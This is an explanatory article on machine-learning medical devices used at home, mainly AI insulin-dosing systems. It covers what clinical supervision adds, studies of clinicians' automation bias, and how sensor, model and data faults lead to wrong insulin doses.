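# AI medical devices used at home without clinical supervision: detecting wrong outputs and keeping the devices secure

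## How AI medical devices work in the home

A machine-learning-enabled (ML-enabled) medical device is a regulated medical device, or a piece of medical software, whose output depends on a model learned from data. Most of these devices are used in hospitals and clinics, where trained staff usually see the output before anyone acts on it. Others are used at home, where the patient or a relative takes the measurement, reads the result and decides what to do. A doctor or nurse may not look at the data until the next appointment.

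Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* that wrong outputs are much harder to detect in the home, and that homes have weaker security than hospitals. Both claims sound plausible, but judging them takes some knowledge of the devices. Blood glucose management is the most useful example because a wrong number can lead to a wrong dose of a dangerous drug within minutes.

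### Why people with diabetes dose insulin

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose, the sugar that cells burn for energy, out of the blood and into the body's tissues. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin. In type 2, the tissues respond to it weakly, and the body often makes too little as well. Everyone with type 1 and many people with type 2 therefore take insulin by injection or from a small pump that delivers it under the skin. A slow background supply, the basal dose, covers the whole day. A bolus is an extra dose taken for a meal or a high glucose reading.

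Getting the amount of insulin right is hard because food, exercise and illness change how much a person needs from day to day. Too much insulin lowers glucose. The brain depends on glucose, so a person whose level falls too far becomes shaky and confused, and may have a seizure, lose consciousness or die. This can happen within hours of a single wrong dose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which usually damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. With almost no insulin, the body burns fat instead of glucose, acids build up in the blood, and the patient may need emergency care within a day or so.

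American devices report glucose in milligrams per deciliter of blood (mg/dL). Elnawawy and colleagues put the low range, hypoglycemia, below 70 to 80 mg/dL and the normal range between 80 and 125. High glucose, or hyperglycemia, begins above 125 during fasting and above 180 two hours after a meal. People on insulin rarely stay within that narrow normal range, and clinicians commonly set them a wider target of 70 to 180 mg/dL for at least 70% of the time.

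### From a sensor reading to a dose

A blood glucose management system (BGMS) combines a glucose sensor or meter, an app and a dosing or prediction algorithm, and sometimes includes an insulin pump. The parts often come from different companies.

An AI insulin-dosing system can start with a reading from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a wearable sensor that estimates blood glucose from the fluid under the skin, typically every five minutes. The sensor sends the reading over Bluetooth to an app on the patient's phone. The app plots the reading and stores it with earlier readings, recent insulin doses, and the meals and carbohydrates that the patient has typed in. In the design that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, the phone then sends the data to a cloud server, where a model forecasts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The system calculates an insulin dose from the forecast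 and sends it back to the phone. A patient who injects by hand sees the dose in the app and decides whether to take it. The app can also send the command directly to a connected pump if the patient wears one.

Products differ in how they get glucose readings and where they process them. In d-Nav, an app that predicts insulin doses, the reading can come through the cloud from a linked meter or continuous glucose monitor (CGM), or the patient can type it in. Some of the computation happens on the phone. Many patients also keep a fingerstick meter, which measures glucose in a drop of blood and can replace the CGM or check its readings.

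Manufacturers publish little about how accurate their glucose forecasts are. For a sense of scale, Elnawawy and colleagues ran their experiment with an academic model by Rubin-Falcone and colleagues. On eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes, the model's forecasts missed the true value by an average of 12.8 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 23.6 mg/dL at 60 minutes. If a 60-minute forecast of 90 mg/dL is off by the average amount, the true value could be about 66, which is low, or about 114, which is normal.

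The step from glucose to dose can be plain arithmetic. A typical bolus calculator uses a formula of this kind:

dose = carbohydrates ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and one unit lowers their glucose by about 40 mg/dL. A 60-gram meal requires 6 units. If the patient starts at 200 mg/dL and aims for 120, the correction adds 2 more. The formula itself isn't learned, but machine learning can forecast the glucose value used in it, or revise the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor as weeks of data accumulate.

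DreaMed Advisor Pro revises the settings, but sources disagree about who receives its advice. Elnawawy and colleagues describe it as an app that patients install on their phones, connect to a smartwatch, a glucose meter and a pump, and use to get recommendations for bolus doses, meal plans and exercise. In its original authorization letter, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2018) called it a prescription device for assisting healthcare professionals in managing patients with type 1 diabetes. Healio's *FDA grants clearance for diabetes decision support software* (2018), which draws on the company's press release, also says the recommendations go to the health care provider.

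The clearance of a later version of Advisor Pro has even stricter wording. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the algorithm is not meant to send recommendations to patients until a certified professional has reviewed and approved them. The software analyzes 21 days of glucose, insulin and meal data, and the physician can approve, reject or change its recommendations. Patients who inject insulin may also get a diary app with a bolus calculator, but a professional has to prescribe and set up the calculator, and it works from numbers that the user types in. Because a clinician reviews the main algorithm's recommendations, Advisor Pro is a poor example of an unsupervised device, even if the data path that Elnawawy and colleagues drew is a fair sketch of how a BGMS can work.

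### Automated pumps are mostly a different technology

The most automated diabetes products are automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, in which an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump from CGM readings without asking the user each time. Users of current systems generally still have to announce their meals. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* that the AID devices then on the market did not use machine learning.

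Some insulin pumps use model-predictive control. The controller uses a mathematical model of how insulin changes glucose to forecast the results of several possible doses. It picks the dose with the best forecast and repeats the process with each new glucose reading. Mitra and colleagues cite SmartAdjust, in the Omnipod 5 pump, and Tandem's Control-IQ as examples, and they expected such algorithms to incorporate machine learning in the near future. They were describing the 2025 market, and newer products may differ.

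This limits what the record of these pumps can show about learned models. An accident with an AID system of that generation is evidence about automation, sensors and users. It applies to learned models only by analogy, when the cause, such as a bad sensor reading, would have been the same with either kind of algorithm.

### Other home devices, and how many there are

Regulators call standalone software "software as a medical device." It runs on a general-purpose computer or phone that the user already owns, as d-Nav does, so the company that sells it has no control over that hardware. Regulators use "software in a medical device" for software bundled with hardware from the same manufacturer. Elnawawy and colleagues put the One Drop Blood Glucose Monitoring System in this group.

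Besides diabetes products, home devices include heart and lung monitors. Heart-rhythm monitors record the heart's electrical signal, and software such as AliveCor's KardiaAI classifies the rhythm. Spirometers, such as NuvoAir's Air Next, measure how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Smartwatch features check for an irregular pulse during the day and may notify the wearer of possible atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) includes KardiaAI, Air Next, an atrial fibrillation feature from Apple and a Verily pulse monitor with "Home" in its name. Results from these devices usually lead the user to see a doctor, whereas a BGMS result may lead to insulin delivery.

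The FDA list has grown quickly. Mitra and colleagues counted more than 1,016 devices on it in December 2024. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 entries in the version FDA updated on September 4, 2026, which covers decisions through the end of June. Each new version of a product can get its own entry, so the number of distinct devices is lower, about 1,195. According to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, none of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.

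The number of these devices meant for the home is unknown, because none of the list's six fields (decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code) records the place of use. Alshahrani identified 11 home sleep apnea tests among the entries from 2023 to mid-2026, but that count covers only part of the list and one kind of device. The review panels give a rough idea of the proportion. Radiology, which is almost never done at home, accounts for 1,230 entries, about 76%. The clinical chemistry panel, which reviewed One Drop and Advisor Pro, has nine entries, and the general hospital panel, which reviewed d-Nav and the diabetes app WellDoc BlueStar, has six. FDA also warns that the list is not exhaustive, so a device missing from it may still contain machine learning.

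### The 2024 survey and its two claims

Elnawawy and colleagues started from the 521 ML-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by late 2022. Analyzing all of them by hand would have taken too long, so they chose 20. They wanted at least one device from each medical specialty, different kinds of diagnosis or treatment within a specialty, equal numbers of standalone and bundled products, and a mix of hospital and home use. They dropped dentistry and hematology because there wasn't enough public information about the devices. The final set had ten standalone and ten bundled products from 13 of the 15 specialties.

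The rest of the study was desk research. For each device, the researchers read the summary the manufacturer submitted to the FDA, identified the type of algorithm, searched the literature for known attacks on that type, and estimated the worst result of a misprediction. A misprediction here means an output wrong enough to worsen a diagnosis or treatment, whatever caused the error. The researchers tested none of the 20 products. Their one experiment, which attacked the Rubin-Falcone model with falsified continuous glucose monitor (CGM) readings, did not compare homes with hospitals either.

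Only three of the 20 devices in the survey have patients among their listed users, and all three are for diabetes. One Drop is for patients alone, while d-Nav and BlueStar are for patients and practitioners. The listed users of Air Next, another device in the sample, are practitioners. Three devices are a very small sample for drawing conclusions about home devices in general.

The algorithms are also less certain than a table of them suggests. FDA notes that manufacturers write most of the public summaries themselves and may leave out their AI methods. Where Elnawawy and colleagues could find no description, they looked for a published algorithm that did the same task with similar inputs and entered that, marking it as a best guess. Six of the 20 entries carry the mark. None of the three patient products does, yet a year later the same group gave a different technique for every one of them:

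| Product | Elnawawy and colleagues | Mitra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Two kinds of neural network, one of them (LSTM) built for sequences | Reinforcement learning, which improves through feedback on its own actions |
| BlueStar | Darknet-53, a neural network | Gradient-boosted decision trees, marked as a guess |
| One Drop | A simple neural network | LSTM, marked as a guess |

Darknet-53 seems an odd entry for BlueStar, since its developers built it to recognize objects in images and BlueStar processes numbers. The d-Nav discrepancy matters more, because Elnawawy and colleagues defended their choice of the Rubin-Falcone model partly by saying that d-Nav uses the same type of network. If d-Nav runs on reinforcement learning, that similarity disappears. An argument about home devices should not depend on what is inside any one of these three.

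Elnawawy and colleagues observe that patients use some devices, such as One Drop, at home "without continuous medical supervision". They say that catching a wrong prediction there would be "much more challenging" than when practitioners operate the device. Many of these patients do have some supervision from a clinician, who sees their data every few weeks or months.

They write that a hospital or clinic will usually have "a higher security budget" than a single patient, and they infer that hospitals are better protected. They wanted to show that no single security design will suit every medical device, and that designers should take effort and cost into account.

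Both claims are observations from a survey of documents, and no measurements support the comparison. Elnawawy and colleagues did not count how many errors patients or practitioners caught, so "much more challenging" is relative to a baseline that nobody in the survey had measured. They also gave no security budgets and did not test a home network against a hospital's. They concede that practitioners may struggle to spot a misprediction too, because patients with the same condition differ widely and staff often have no earlier data on the person they are treating.

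## What clinical supervision adds, and how often it catches errors

Measuring how often clinicians catch wrong outputs requires first defining clinical supervision. Elnawawy and colleagues describe it inconsistently. When explaining how they chose devices, they write that patients use some of them at home "without medical supervision", but in their findings they add the word "continuous". A patient whose doctor reviews their glucose data every month is supervised, but not continuously, so only the second description fits.

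### Four functions of supervision

Clinical supervision means that trained staff compare a device's output with the patient and with other measurements, and can overrule it. That involves four functions:

- Independent measurement: someone measures the same quantity in another way, for example with a fingerstick.
- Trained judgment: someone with medical training asks whether the output makes sense for this patient. A reading of 45 mg/dL is suspicious if the patient is alert, cheerful and halfway through lunch.
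- Power to intervene: someone can stop a pump, change a dose or give sugar at once.
- A shared record: the reading and the decision go into a file that the next shift, a specialist or an investigator can read.

Human control over an AI device doesn't always include the power to intervene while the device is in use. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on regulation, distinguishes control over what a model learns from control over the device during clinical use, such as an override or an emergency stop. A manufacturer that vets every update to its model has the first kind of control, but that doesn't let it stop a pump that is about to deliver the wrong dose.

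Timing matters for all four functions. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) counts among AI errors those that can cause harm "if undetected or detected too late". With insulin, detecting an error after an hour can be too late.

Under continuous supervision, staff see the output soon after it appears and can act before an error causes harm. Under periodic review, a clinician looks at stored data every few weeks or months. This may show that a patient's glucose drops most nights, and the clinician can then lower the dose, but can't stop an individual wrong dose before it is injected. Some patients have only a prescription, meaning that a doctor decided once that the device suited them and hears nothing more unless they call.

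### The same sensor in a hospital bed and at home

A CGM is a good test of these distinctions because people wear the same kind of sensor in both places. The most recent professional guidance comes from Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues (2026), in *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*. Their panel of 26 specialists wrote it for hospitalized adults who are not critically ill. They recommend that staff confirm the sensor with a bedside blood test:

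- during the first 24 hours after insertion, for example before meals, at bedtime and at night
- when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL or above 270
- when the reading doesn't fit the patient's symptoms or condition
- when the patient has taken something that interferes with the sensor, such as a very high dose of acetaminophen

If the two readings differ by more than 20% at sensor values above 100 mg/dL, or by more than 20 mg/dL at lower values, the panel also says staff should recalibrate the sensor if the model allows it. If the gap persists, they should replace the sensor or stop using it. Meanwhile, they should treat the patient according to the lower reading, since too much insulin is the more immediate danger.

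In the earlier dosing example, the patient's glucose falls by 40 mg/dL for each unit of insulin, and the target is 120. If the sensor reads 210 and a blood test reads 160, the correction dose is 2.25 units based on the sensor but 1 unit based on the blood test. If the blood test is right, the larger dose would lower the patient's glucose to about 70, on the edge of hypoglycemia.

The nurse would find that error on the first day, when there is a blood test before each meal. On the third day, a reading of 210 triggers no test because it lies between the thresholds of 70 and 270. A falsely normal reading is worse. If the sensor shows 150 while the patient's true glucose is 60, the reading triggers neither an alarm nor a blood test. The numerical rules are good at catching falsely extreme readings, but catching a falsely normal one depends on someone noticing that the patient is shaky or confused.

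Hospital staff therefore don't confirm every dose, although the guidance used to be stricter. According to the review *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults*, most professional societies in 2024 still wanted blood tests to confirm glucose sensor readings, because they were unsure how accurate the sensors were in hospital patients.

Intensive care units remain more careful. *Association of continuous glucose monitoring with in-hospital adverse outcomes* describes a protocol in which clinicians did not treat on the sensor reading alone when it conflicted with the patient's condition. If the patient was in shock or the sensor seemed faulty, they tested the blood before changing treatment. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Guided Insulin Infusion in Critically Ill Patients* describes another unit, where a computer calculator uses sensor values to guide an insulin drip,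 but only after staff validate the sensor against bedside tests. This resembles an automated pump at home, where an algorithm sets the insulin from sensor readings, except that a nurse checks the sensor.

Glucose alarms let hospital staff intervene. Olsen and colleagues set the low alarm at 80 mg/dL for most patients, which leaves some time before glucose reaches 70, and the high alarm at 250. They would prefer the sensor to transmit to the nurses' station. Where a hospital has no such link, a patient who is well enough can hear the alarm and tell the staff. The patient is then the first to respond, as at home, but a nurse is nearby to bring glucose and stay with them.

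Even in hospital, staff don't watch a patient's glucose curve continuously. *Recommendations on the use of the flash continuous glucose monitoring system*, a Latin American consensus, recommends that nurses record the data at least every 8 hours and that the medical team evaluate it at least every 12. Between these checks, the patient depends on alarms and on whoever is in the room.

Keeping the record also takes work. Most hospital record systems can't take in continuous sensor data, so Olsen and colleagues ask staff to enter by hand any values they act on, along with alarm settings and what they did in response. They want sensor readings kept distinct from blood tests so that a later reader can tell which number led to a dose. The British guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* also recommends a written policy for wearable devices, staff training and a yearly audit,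 and few households have anything similar.

Nobody seems to have established how often these checks find a problem. Olsen and colleagues precisely define a disagreement between sensor and blood test but don't report how often one occurs on the ward. The nearest figure they report comes from a review of monitoring around surgery, where devices malfunctioned in 9% of cases, typically because the sensor had a fault or came off by accident. A missing sensor is easy to spot, so this figure is little help in estimating how often devices give readings that are wrong but plausible.

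Studies of patient outcomes offer indirect evidence of what supervision adds. Olsen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of six trials with 979 participants, in which hospital patients with a continuous glucose monitor spent about 7 percentage points more time in the target range than patients who had only bedside tests. Two later trials found no significant benefit. A third combined the sensor with a protocol for adjusting insulin and a specialist diabetes team, and time in range rose by about 15 percentage points. The panel suspects that missing protocols and uneven training explain part of the difference. This is plausible, but the trials also enrolled different patients, and none compared supervised with unsupervised use of the same sensor.

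A sensor does not necessarily need as much checking at home as it does in hospital. Poor circulation, acidosis and severe anemia can distort readings, and many common hospital drugs have not been tested for their effect on the sensors. A reasonably healthy person at home avoids most of these problems, but some remain, such as a falsely low reading when the wearer lies on the sensor.

Home and hospital use also overlap. Olsen and colleagues advise hospitals to let patients keep running their own insulin pumps if they can do so safely, and to have staff reassess that ability at each contact. These patients operate the pump much as they did at home. The hospital adds scheduled blood tests, visits from trained staff, and help within minutes if the patient can't manage. At home, the patient may own a fingerstick meter and may share data with a relative or a clinic, but households vary in whether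 anyone uses the meter or the data in time.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Hospital protocols set out what staff should do, but they don't show how well clinicians notice a machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even when other information contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a nurse makes the first kind of error by giving insulin for a falsely high glucose reading, and the second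 by ignoring a confused patient because no alarm has sounded.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, surveyed 259 clinicians from nine US states. The participants read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model. The analysis covered the predictions the researchers had flagged as potentially harmful, about nine in ten of which were wrong. Clinicians working alone made 62% of these decisions correctly, compared with 50% for those who saw the model's predictions. Those who saw the predictions gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones.

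Even without AI, clinicians got only 62% of these decisions right. A supervisor who ignored the AI completely would often have chosen the wrong treatment anyway.

The other half of the participants saw a message that the model was deferring to them in place of each flagged prediction. Their accuracy was 55%, but they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

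The same team published an earlier version of this experiment in *JAMA* in 2023, which randomized 457 clinicians in 13 states to see AI predictions with or without explanations, according to The Hospitalist. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a sound model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help clinicians recover their accuracy, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

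Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, so some physicians may never have read the planted errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. It also tested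 a general chatbot rather than a regulated dosing device.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
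|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced readers still went wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion.

The experiment closest to insulin dosing had much more favorable results. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians had to set hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They wrote down their own doses, saw the AI's recommendation, and then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe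 ones.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. The paper's abstract gives 92%, which also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose. Asking a senior colleague is an underrated part of supervision. Junior physicians did so 70% of the time and senior ones 28%.

These numbers are probably optimistic. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. Participants worked without time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, physicians with these rates would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Some of those 287 refusals might be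 reasonable, since doctors disagree about the right doses, but a real ward could hardly sustain that many.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the group, recorded where the physicians looked. When the advice was unsafe, the physicians spent longer on the AI screen but did not go back to the monitor or the chart any more than usual. They apparently caught the bad doses by comparing them with what they already had in mind, without investigating further. That works for a tenfold overdose but would work less well for a dose that is 30% too high.

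The experiments differ too much to yield a single detection rate, but the size of the error seems to matter a great deal. Working conditions also matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment, pathology experts relied more on AI advice when they were short of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says automation bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

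People with less training also seem more likely to be misled by wrong AI outputs. In Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 survey, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although the researchers did not test that difference for statistical significance. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar pattern in radiography, where wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. These results may not apply to patients with no training, because the participants were reading other people's scans and charts, and a patient judging their own glucose has different information.

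Better design can recover some of the loss. In a trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a traffic light beside each piece of a chatbot's advice, colored according to ratings from three other AI models. Participants also saw the chatbot's accuracy on standard tests. Half the advice was wrong, and the group that saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the group that didn't. Ratings from other software can apparently help a human supervisor, and can be provided outside a hospital.

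*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI. Colleagues can therefore spread an error as well as catch it. In the Festor simulation, two junior physicians who had decided to stop the unsafe dose changed their minds after the nurse, following a script, argued for it.

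All of these studies used surveys or simulations, and none involved a glucose device. They also don't show how often staff intercept a wrong output on a working ward. Kale and colleagues designed a review of randomized trials that could help by comparing how often an AI wrongly recommended a drug with how often the patient received it. In early searches, they found that trials often did not mention adverse events.

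### What the patient knows that the clinician doesn't

Elnawawy and colleagues concede that practitioners also struggle to detect wrong outputs, because patients vary and staff often have no earlier data on them. Staff typically lack this data when they use a device only for rare procedures or in emergencies. The survey's examples of such devices include GI Genius, which looks for lesions in the bowel, and the NuVasive Pulse System, which monitors nerves during spinal surgery.

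Diabetes at home is close to the opposite case. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, or about 105,000 a year, all from one person. Olsen and colleagues note that outpatient care normally works from at least 14 days of sensor data, while most hospital patients go home before collecting that much. Someone who has lived with diabetes for ten years may also know things the doctor on call doesn't, such as that pizza raises their glucose five hours later or that their hands always shake at a reading of 60.

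This advantage has limits. A person diagnosed last month has no such history. Past readings also can't confirm the current one, and if they came from the same brand of sensor, they may share its faults. For example, a sensor that always reads 15% high produces a consistent record. Familiarity with their own body helps patients judge whether a reading is unusual, but they still need another measurement to find out whether it is correct.

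### What is lost at home and what is only weakened

Of the four functions, only trained judgment is entirely missing at home, at least in the minutes before a dose. Nobody with medical training checks then whether the device's output makes sense, though a clinician may look at the data later and the patient's own knowledge may partly compensate.

Anyone with a fingerstick meter can still check their glucose independently, but this safeguard is weaker at home because the patient has to decide to test, whereas a hospital protocol requires the test at set times. Patients can also intervene by refusing a recommended dose, suspending a pump or drinking juice. They can't do so when they are asleep or when low glucose has already made them confused, which is when they most need to. The record stays in the app and often in the cloud, but it may reach a clinician weeks later, or never if the patient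 has only a prescription.

The balance is different for a heart-rhythm monitor. Most homes have no second instrument to check its result, so the patient can't get an independent measurement until they see a doctor. But an appointment usually follows, which gives the doctor time to assess the result.

For insulin, home use removes a check that is inconsistent even among professionals. Physicians in a calm simulation stopped about five in six extreme doses, so the lack of supervision is a serious loss when a device makes a gross error. Clinicians often accepted subtler mistakes, so their supervision offers less protection against those. Elnawawy and colleagues' phrase "much more challenging" is easiest to defend for large errors that a trained person would spot at a glance. When a wrong number looks plausible, a second measurement, which a patient can take at home, is more useful than a second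 opinion.

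## What counts as a misprediction, and how it causes harm

Whether an output counts as a misprediction depends on its effect on diagnosis or treatment, so no fixed error size can define one. Two glucose readings can both be 20 mg/dL too high but affect treatment differently. If a system reports 270 when the true glucose is 250, the patient takes slightly too much insulin and probably comes to no harm. If it reports 85 when the true glucose is 65, the patient doesn't take the sugar they urgently need.

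Elnawawy and colleagues also treat small errors as benign. They rated a misprediction potentially fatal if the device was for medical emergencies and an expert wouldn't have time to check the output. Eight of the 20 products got that rating, including two that patients use, d-Nav and One Drop. The criterion fits spinal surgery better than routine insulin dosing at home, where no expert is present.

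### How different faults lead to the same dose

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the target is 110. The sensor shows 180, but the true value is 100. With no meal to cover, the calculator recommends:

(180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units

The patient needs no insulin. The 1.4 units are expected to lower the patient's glucose by 1.4 × 50 = 70 mg/dL, from 100 to 30, which is dangerously low. If the sensor keeps reading 80 too high, it will show 110 when the true value is 30. The patient would see a reading exactly on target, and the low-glucose alarm would not sound.

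The calculation leaves out several factors that could make the real low milder. Insulin works over several hours, during which the patient may eat, or feel shaky and drink juice. The liver also releases stored glucose as the level falls, and the effect of one unit varies from day to day. The low could be worse if the patient gets a new bolus while an earlier one is still active, which *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) describes as bolus stacking.

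A faulty sensor is only one way to arrive at those 1.4 units:

| Fault | What happens when the true glucose is 100 | Is the software's output wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The sensor correctly shows 100, but the model forecasts a rise to 180 that never comes | Yes |
| Sensor fault | The sensor shows 180 | Yes |
| Wrong entry | The patient's meter shows 100, and the patient types 180 | Yes |
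| Lost connection | The app keeps using a reading of 180 from before the signal dropped | Yes |
| Delivery fault | The software correctly recommends no insulin, but the pump delivers 1.4 units | No |

An attacker who altered the reading on its way to the app could cause the same overdose. Retraining would help only with the model error. When the sensor, the patient or the connection supplies a wrong number, even a perfect model gives a wrong output. That output still counts as a misprediction because the patient gets the wrong treatment. A delivery fault lowers the patient's glucose just as much, but it is not a misprediction.

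### Obvious faults and silent ones

Some faults can cause injuries even though they alert the user by setting off an alarm or stopping the device. In November 2026, FDA announced a Class I recall, its most serious category, of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the agency's notice, these pumps can falsely detect a blockage. The pump then sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts the pump. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28. An alarm only helps if someone responds to it promptly, and these alarms could recur.

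A silent fault produces a believable number. The sensor that shows 180 in the example looks the same as a working sensor, and nothing on the screen prompts the patient to check it.

Software can also turn an obvious fault into a hidden one. A lost connection normally leaves a visible gap in the glucose curve, but a model needs a number for every time step, so developers have to decide how to fill the gap. Elnawawy and colleagues had to set up their experiment to keep the model from treating missing glucose readings as zeros. *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of forecasting models, filled missing carbohydrate entries with zeros for up to 12 hours after the last valid entry. This is reasonable for research data, since people don't usually log meals they haven't eaten, but it means that a meal someone forgot to log looks the same as one they skipped.

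### What an average error hides

Developers usually report the accuracy of a glucose forecast as its root mean square error (RMSE). They square each error, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − true value)²)

Elnawawy and colleagues report that the Rubin-Falcone model has a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 18.2 mg/dL when predicting 30 minutes ahead and 31.7 mg/dL at 60 minutes. Its mean absolute errors are lower, at 12.8 and 23.6 mg/dL, because RMSE squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight.

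The usual measure of a glucose sensor's accuracy is the mean absolute relative difference (MARD). Testers compare each sensor reading with a reference measurement, express the gap as a percentage of the reference, and average the percentages. A 10% error is 6 mg/dL when the true glucose is 60 mg/dL and 30 mg/dL when it is 300 mg/dL.

All of these averages can look good even when a few errors are dangerous. Suppose 99 out of 100 forecasts are off by 8 mg/dL and one is off by 80, the size of the error in the dosing example. The average error is 8.7 mg/dL and the RMSE is 11.3, well below the Rubin-Falcone model's 18.2. A sensor takes 288 readings a day, so if the model makes a forecast at each reading, about three forecasts a day will be off by 80 mg/dL.

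An error grid sorts forecasts by the likely consequences of their errors. It plots each forecast against the true value and divides the plot into zones from A, where the error has little clinical effect, to E, where it could lead to dangerous treatment. The zone boundaries differ between versions of the grid.

Jeffries and colleagues used both kinds of measure on data from insulin pump users in a public collection of 13 datasets. Their best model had an RMSE of 19.95 mg/dL at 30 minutes and a MARD of 10.8%. About 88% of its forecasts fell in zone A and 0.53% in zones C to E. At 288 forecasts a day, about three would fall in zones C to E every two days, although bad forecasts probably cluster around meals and insulin doses. For forecasts up to 15 minutes ahead, extending a straight line from recent readings worked about as well as several of the complex models.

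Namazi and Shakeri tested 60-minute forecasts on data from four clinical trials. The trained models had an RMSE of about 22 to 35 mg/dL, and between 0.6% and 3% of forecasts fell in zones C to E of a different grid. The errors were largest in the two trials with young children. These 2026 results are close to those of the older Rubin-Falcone model, but the data differ too much to show whether forecasting has improved.

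Some studies report much lower errors. *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* (2026) lists studies that forecast glucose 80 to 90 minutes ahead with an RMSE as low as 6.46 mg/dL, though another study reports 23.45 at that range. The low errors may not carry over to new patients. Jeffries and colleagues cite an RMSE of 15.4 at one hour for the Gluformer model on an earlier dataset. In their own benchmark, the same model had an RMSE of 21.97 at 30 minutes, even though the shorter forecast should be easier.

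### Accurate forecasts can still give bad advice

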